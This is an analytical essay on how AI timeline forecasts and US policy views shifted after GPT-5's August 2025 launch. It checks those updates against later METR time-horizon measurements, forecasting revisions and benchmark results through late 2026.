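David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X within two days that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that those narratives had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". He also praised the strong improvement in quality and price, and acknowledged that the situation could change.

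Sacks's argument is mostly about how AI progress would unfold, and only indirectly about the timing of AGI. He was right that no company had pulled away by August 2025. But believers in a rapid takeoff expected it to begin once AI could do much of the work of AI research, and even *AI 2027* put that well over a year away. Close competition in the summer of 2025 was about as likely on their view as on his, so it barely favors either. It is better evidence about who would reach AGI first, and by how much, than about when AGI will arrive.

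Cowen's response shows that someone can like GPT-5 without expecting AGI soon. He was pleased with the model but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than Sacks and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The Financial Times reported analysts' view that, with AGI no longer considered a risk, Washington had turned to ensuring that American chips and models dominated the world. As Obsolete notes, the newspaper also quoted a think-tank researcher who said the administration was pushing to export American AI because beliefs about the likelihood of a sudden takeoff had changed. Soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Transformer raised the concern that policymakers would take false comfort from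 the launch and see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent.

Mowshowitz disputed that GPT-5 had caused the officials' position or policies. He wrote that Sacks had been saying the same things ever since he joined the administration, which had already been pursuing market share for American chips for months. It had agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates before anyone had tried GPT-5. On this account, the launch gave officials a new argument for policies they had already chosen.

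The order of events supports him on the overall direction of policy. It supports him less clearly on the H20 decision, which came after the launch, though the timing alone does not show that GPT-5 influenced it. Transformer reported that White House technology staff had apparently not vetted the arrangement, under which the government would take 15% of the revenue, so a careful reassessment of AGI timelines is an unlikely explanation.

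Mowshowitz's essay also warned that the impression of failure could mislead the government into very poor decisions. This is in some tension with his other claim, but the two fit together if they concern different people. Sacks had a settled position, but many others in Washington did not, and the AI safety advocate Dave Kasten described how widely they were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure." Much of Kasten's evidence came from people who barely used AI. Employers' rules kept some of them from using certain models at work, so they knew only the one they had first tried at home. People in that position had to rely on headlines and colleagues, and they are the most likely to have changed their minds because of the launch.

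Sacks and Krishnan had no measurements of GPT-5 that METR and the reviewers lacked, so their confidence adds almost no evidence for someone who has already taken those results into account. Krishnan's claim also depends on what "imminent" means. GPT-5 was good evidence for his view if the word means within a few months, but it did not come close to disproving that AGI could arrive within a few years. Greenblatt, after lengthening his timelines, still gave full automation of AI research about a 15% chance by the start of 2029. Even Marcus, who considered AGI by 2029 very unlikely, expected it in roughly 8 to 15 years.

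## Checking the August 2025 updates against later models

Most of these forecasts are for 2029 or later, so nobody can score them yet. But they depended on expectations about the following year or two, and readers can now check many of those against models released in the 16 months since.

### How to score an update

A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. To score an update, compare the old and new forecasts for the same event. Over 2025, Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%:

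| Outcome | Score at 25% | Score at 15% | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation arrives by then | 0.5625 | 0.7225 | worse by 0.16 |
| It does not | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | better by 0.04 |

The update costs him four times as much in the first case as it gains him in the second. It improves his expected score only if the chance p of automation by 2029 is below 20%:

0.16 × p = 0.04 × (1 − p), so p = 0.20

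Anyone who now puts that chance above 20% should expect the update to hurt his score. He may still have reasoned well, because good reasoning from noisy evidence sometimes moves people away from the truth. The hypothetical forecaster who also started at 25% gave a jump only a 30% chance even if short timelines were true. So if they are true, she had a 70% chance of seeing no jump, and lowering her forecast would have been the right response to that evidence.

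A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 15% forecast was well reasoned, because about one in seven such forecasts should come true. A critic who faults the reasoning has to find a mistake the forecaster could have avoided at the time, such as counting the same evidence twice or ignoring a published measurement.

### Time horizons after GPT-5

Greenblatt also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years, and that prediction is already partly testable. Starting from GPT-5, it implies:

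expected horizon = GPT-5's horizon × 2^(days since 7 August 2025 / 170)

| Model | Date | At Greenblatt's rate | METR's estimate | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 3.5 hours | 2.7 hours | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 3.6 hours | 4.8 hours | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 7.5 hours | about 12 hours | TH1.1 |
| Best public model | 20 November 2026 | 15.6 or 24.2 hours | up to 27 hours | new tasks |

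The first two models came out five days apart but implied very different doubling times for the horizon since GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, implied about 450 days, and Claude Opus 4.5 implied about 102. METR's David Rein discusses Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes in AXRP's *47* (2026). METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published on 19 November, supported the August pessimism, but its result for Opus 4.5 a month later removed that support.

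Claude Opus 4.6 was also well above Greenblatt's rate, but Cotra gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes Greenblatt's 7.5 hours. METR's suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 report used new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 110 days. The 27 hours should not be compared directly with Greenblatt's forecast. His rate gives 15.6 hours if it starts from GPT-5's TH1 estimate, which would make the forecast far too slow, and 24.2 hours if it starts from the TH1.1 estimate, which would make it almost exactly right. Doubling every 110 days from the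 same two estimates would have given about 45 or 70 hours. Either growth was slower than that for part of the period, or the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks that take people equally long.

The doubling time is better evidence, because it depends less on a suite's overall difficulty. At 110 days per doubling, horizons double 4.3 times between GPT-5's launch and METR's report, compared with 2.8 times at Greenblatt's rate. The 80% horizon also grew faster than he expected. GPT-5's was 32 minutes on TH1.1, and at 170 days per doubling the best models would have reached 3 hours in October 2026. They reached it in April, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

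Greenblatt chose a slower rate than he had measured for 2025 because he suspected that o3 had brought a one-time jump. Epoch AI's later study suggests he was right about the jump, but that reasoning models also kept improving faster than earlier models after it.

In August 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which required the time horizon to double every 96 days. Starting from 3 hours in mid-April 2026, reaching them by then requires 5.8 doublings in 626 days, or one every 108 days. METR reported almost exactly that pace in November, though its new tasks might put the 80% horizon lower.

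A tenfold increase each year equals a doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that rate from TH1.1 and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The same argument was one of the better ones for longer timelines in August 2025. METR's trend showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the prediction extends through 2027.

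Optimists can also overreact to a single model. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being above 15 hours and an 80% chance of it being below 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to her original median. The new tasks make this comparison uncertain too, but her January forecast may turn out to be more accurate than her March revision.

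### The reversals of early 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward its forecasts for the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's moved to roughly mid-2029, slightly earlier than the end-of-2029 date he had given two weeks after GPT-5's launch. He had lengthened his timelines further in the autumn, then reversed that change over the winter.

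One reason AI Futures Project gave was that the time horizons METR measured for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. The group had also switched to TH1.1, where that trend was steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The group also cited Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

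Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. This removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that accounts for about 6 of the 18 months by which his median moved, or less if doublings speed up, as he expects.

Only part of the reversal is therefore evidence about how fast AI improved after August. Another part came from METR changing its tasks, and METR did not regard the steeper trend on TH1.1 as a finding about AI. A third part came from Kokotajlo's lower requirement, which was a judgement about how far AI still had to go.

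In their next revision, in August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly. They stopped relying mainly on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and instead gave most weight to how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies. By then Greenblatt privately estimated that AI had made the people doing AI research and development about 1.7 times as productive. He had also talked about a "pretraining overhang", presumably gains from better pretraining that companies had not yet realized. Halstead thought this overhang might push progress in 2026 above the trend.

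The overhang explanation is consistent with OpenAI's pretraining loss having fallen much faster since early 2026. If it is right, it weakens one of Greenblatt's reasons for pessimism in August 2025, which was that several large training runs had brought no big jump. Those runs would have shown that companies were having trouble with pretraining that year, not that pretraining had reached a limit.

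### The November 2026 revision

A much larger change followed on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to Greenblatt's full automation of AI research. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

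Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on the company's capability index, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026:

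1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In other words, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. This is a far stronger claim than Greenblatt's, whose 1.7 refers to staff productivity. Research also needs chips and time for experiments, so doubling each researcher's productivity does not double the rate of progress.

Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. GPT-5, by contrast, was within the range they had forecast. If METR is right, its finding justifies a much bigger update than GPT-5's launch did, in the opposite direction.

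The finding is less secure than a benchmark score. 凤凰网 reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be too small to matter. METR also disclosed that much of the evidence it considered most informative had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic had redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders cannot check part of the argument.

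Some of the November revisions may have been overdue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspected that many people were correcting earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a fast internal pace for months. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others were now updating too much. His complaint also applies to August 2025, since people who change their forecasts only when something makes headlines tend to move late and then too far.

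METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, two months after GPT-5's launch, so forecasters could not have observed it when they updated in August. If automation does arrive in 2027, Greenblatt's 15% estimate will score badly, mostly because of an acceleration that began after he published it.

### How larger groups did

The 421 people whose forecasts for 2025 Epoch AI reviewed had made them around the start of that year, before anyone could react to GPT-5. Most expected machines that could outdo people at every task within 15 years. On benchmarks, the year went about as fast as they had predicted:

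| Test | What it measures | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |

Their forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath and too high for SWE-bench Verified. AI progress that year matched or beat the expectations of this optimistic group, so it did not stagnate, whatever people thought of GPT-5.

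Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, was one of the few people who made numerical forecasts in the month of the launch. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, less than six points above the 26.3% that OpenAI had just reported for GPT-5. Most of the panel was less optimistic. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early.

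Todd did better on METR's 80% horizon, which he predicted would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026. For three of the five formal forecasts he reviewed in October, the result was within his interval or on course to be. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He gives two reasons for the misses. He could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also treated every point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a test with a low score can be much closer to being solved than it looks. Both are mistakes in extending a trend, and both would have made GPT-5's small gains look like stronger evidence of a slowdown than they were.

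Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. AI progress sped up over that period, which favours forecasters with the shortest timelines, including any who always predict fast progress. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about who will be right next.

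### Claims of a plateau

The claim that AI had hit a wall in August 2025 was wrong, at least for work with checkable answers. Besides the gains in task length and on FrontierMath, Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such advances in July 2025.

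Unlike Greenblatt's 15%, the plateau claim was poorly supported when people made it. Around the day of the launch, METR published a time horizon for GPT-5 that was on the long-run trend. Anyone who wrote later that month that progress had nearly stopped needed a reason to discount that measurement, and most did not mention it.

### The absence of a jump

Greenblatt's narrower conclusion, that very fast progress had not arrived by August 2025, has held up. He had said in July that a 6-hour horizon would change his mind about GPT-5, and no model that METR had measured by the end of the year reached it.

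The reader who thought GPT-5 counted against *AI 2027*'s published curve was also right about the rest of 2025. The curve required a model that year with an 80% horizon eight times as long as GPT-5's, and in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the reader doubted that one would appear. The best models did not reach an 80% horizon of even 3 hours until April 2026.

But missing the curve made little difference to the accuracy of the scenario as a whole. In February 2026, AI Futures Project calculated that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July it had raised the figure to about 75%. Todd cites a later range of 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario even underestimated how much the leading AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65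 billion.

Some people went further and inferred from the lack of a jump that no acceleration was coming. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that an acceleration began within two months of the launch. GPT-5 was evidence about OpenAI's methods in the summer of 2025, so it could not rule out better methods that autumn.

### Whether progress carries over to other work

Results from later models have not settled whether AI that excels at checkable tasks will soon do everything else. In METR's November tests, models tried to design new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, however, so the disagreement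 is about how far behind AI is and how quickly it is catching up.

Tests on ordinary office work gave similar results. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest numerical case for caution in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compared projections based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had already found similarly large gaps between software tasks and using a computer by sight, so gaps of this size are not surprising. More important for timelines, Naam also found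 that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If that continues, the pace METR measures will be a poor guide to when AI can do real research, though this is only four months of data from one company.

By contrast, revenue exceeded the forecasts of Epoch AI's respondents, who expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models more useful than even this optimistic group had expected, although GPT-5 disappointed many people that year.

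Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about rapid change, did not want the launch counted as evidence for their view. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", which will take decades to transform the economy because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. A month after the launch, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) suggested that readers whom GPT-5 had moved towards this view might have misunderstood it. Because the thesis is about slow adoption, neither one weak model nor the strong models of 2026 are much evidence about whether it is right. It would be seriously weakened if AI began to transform output and employment within a few years. Todd saw no large effect on either by October 2026, but he and most other forecasters, including many with short timelines, had not expected one by then.
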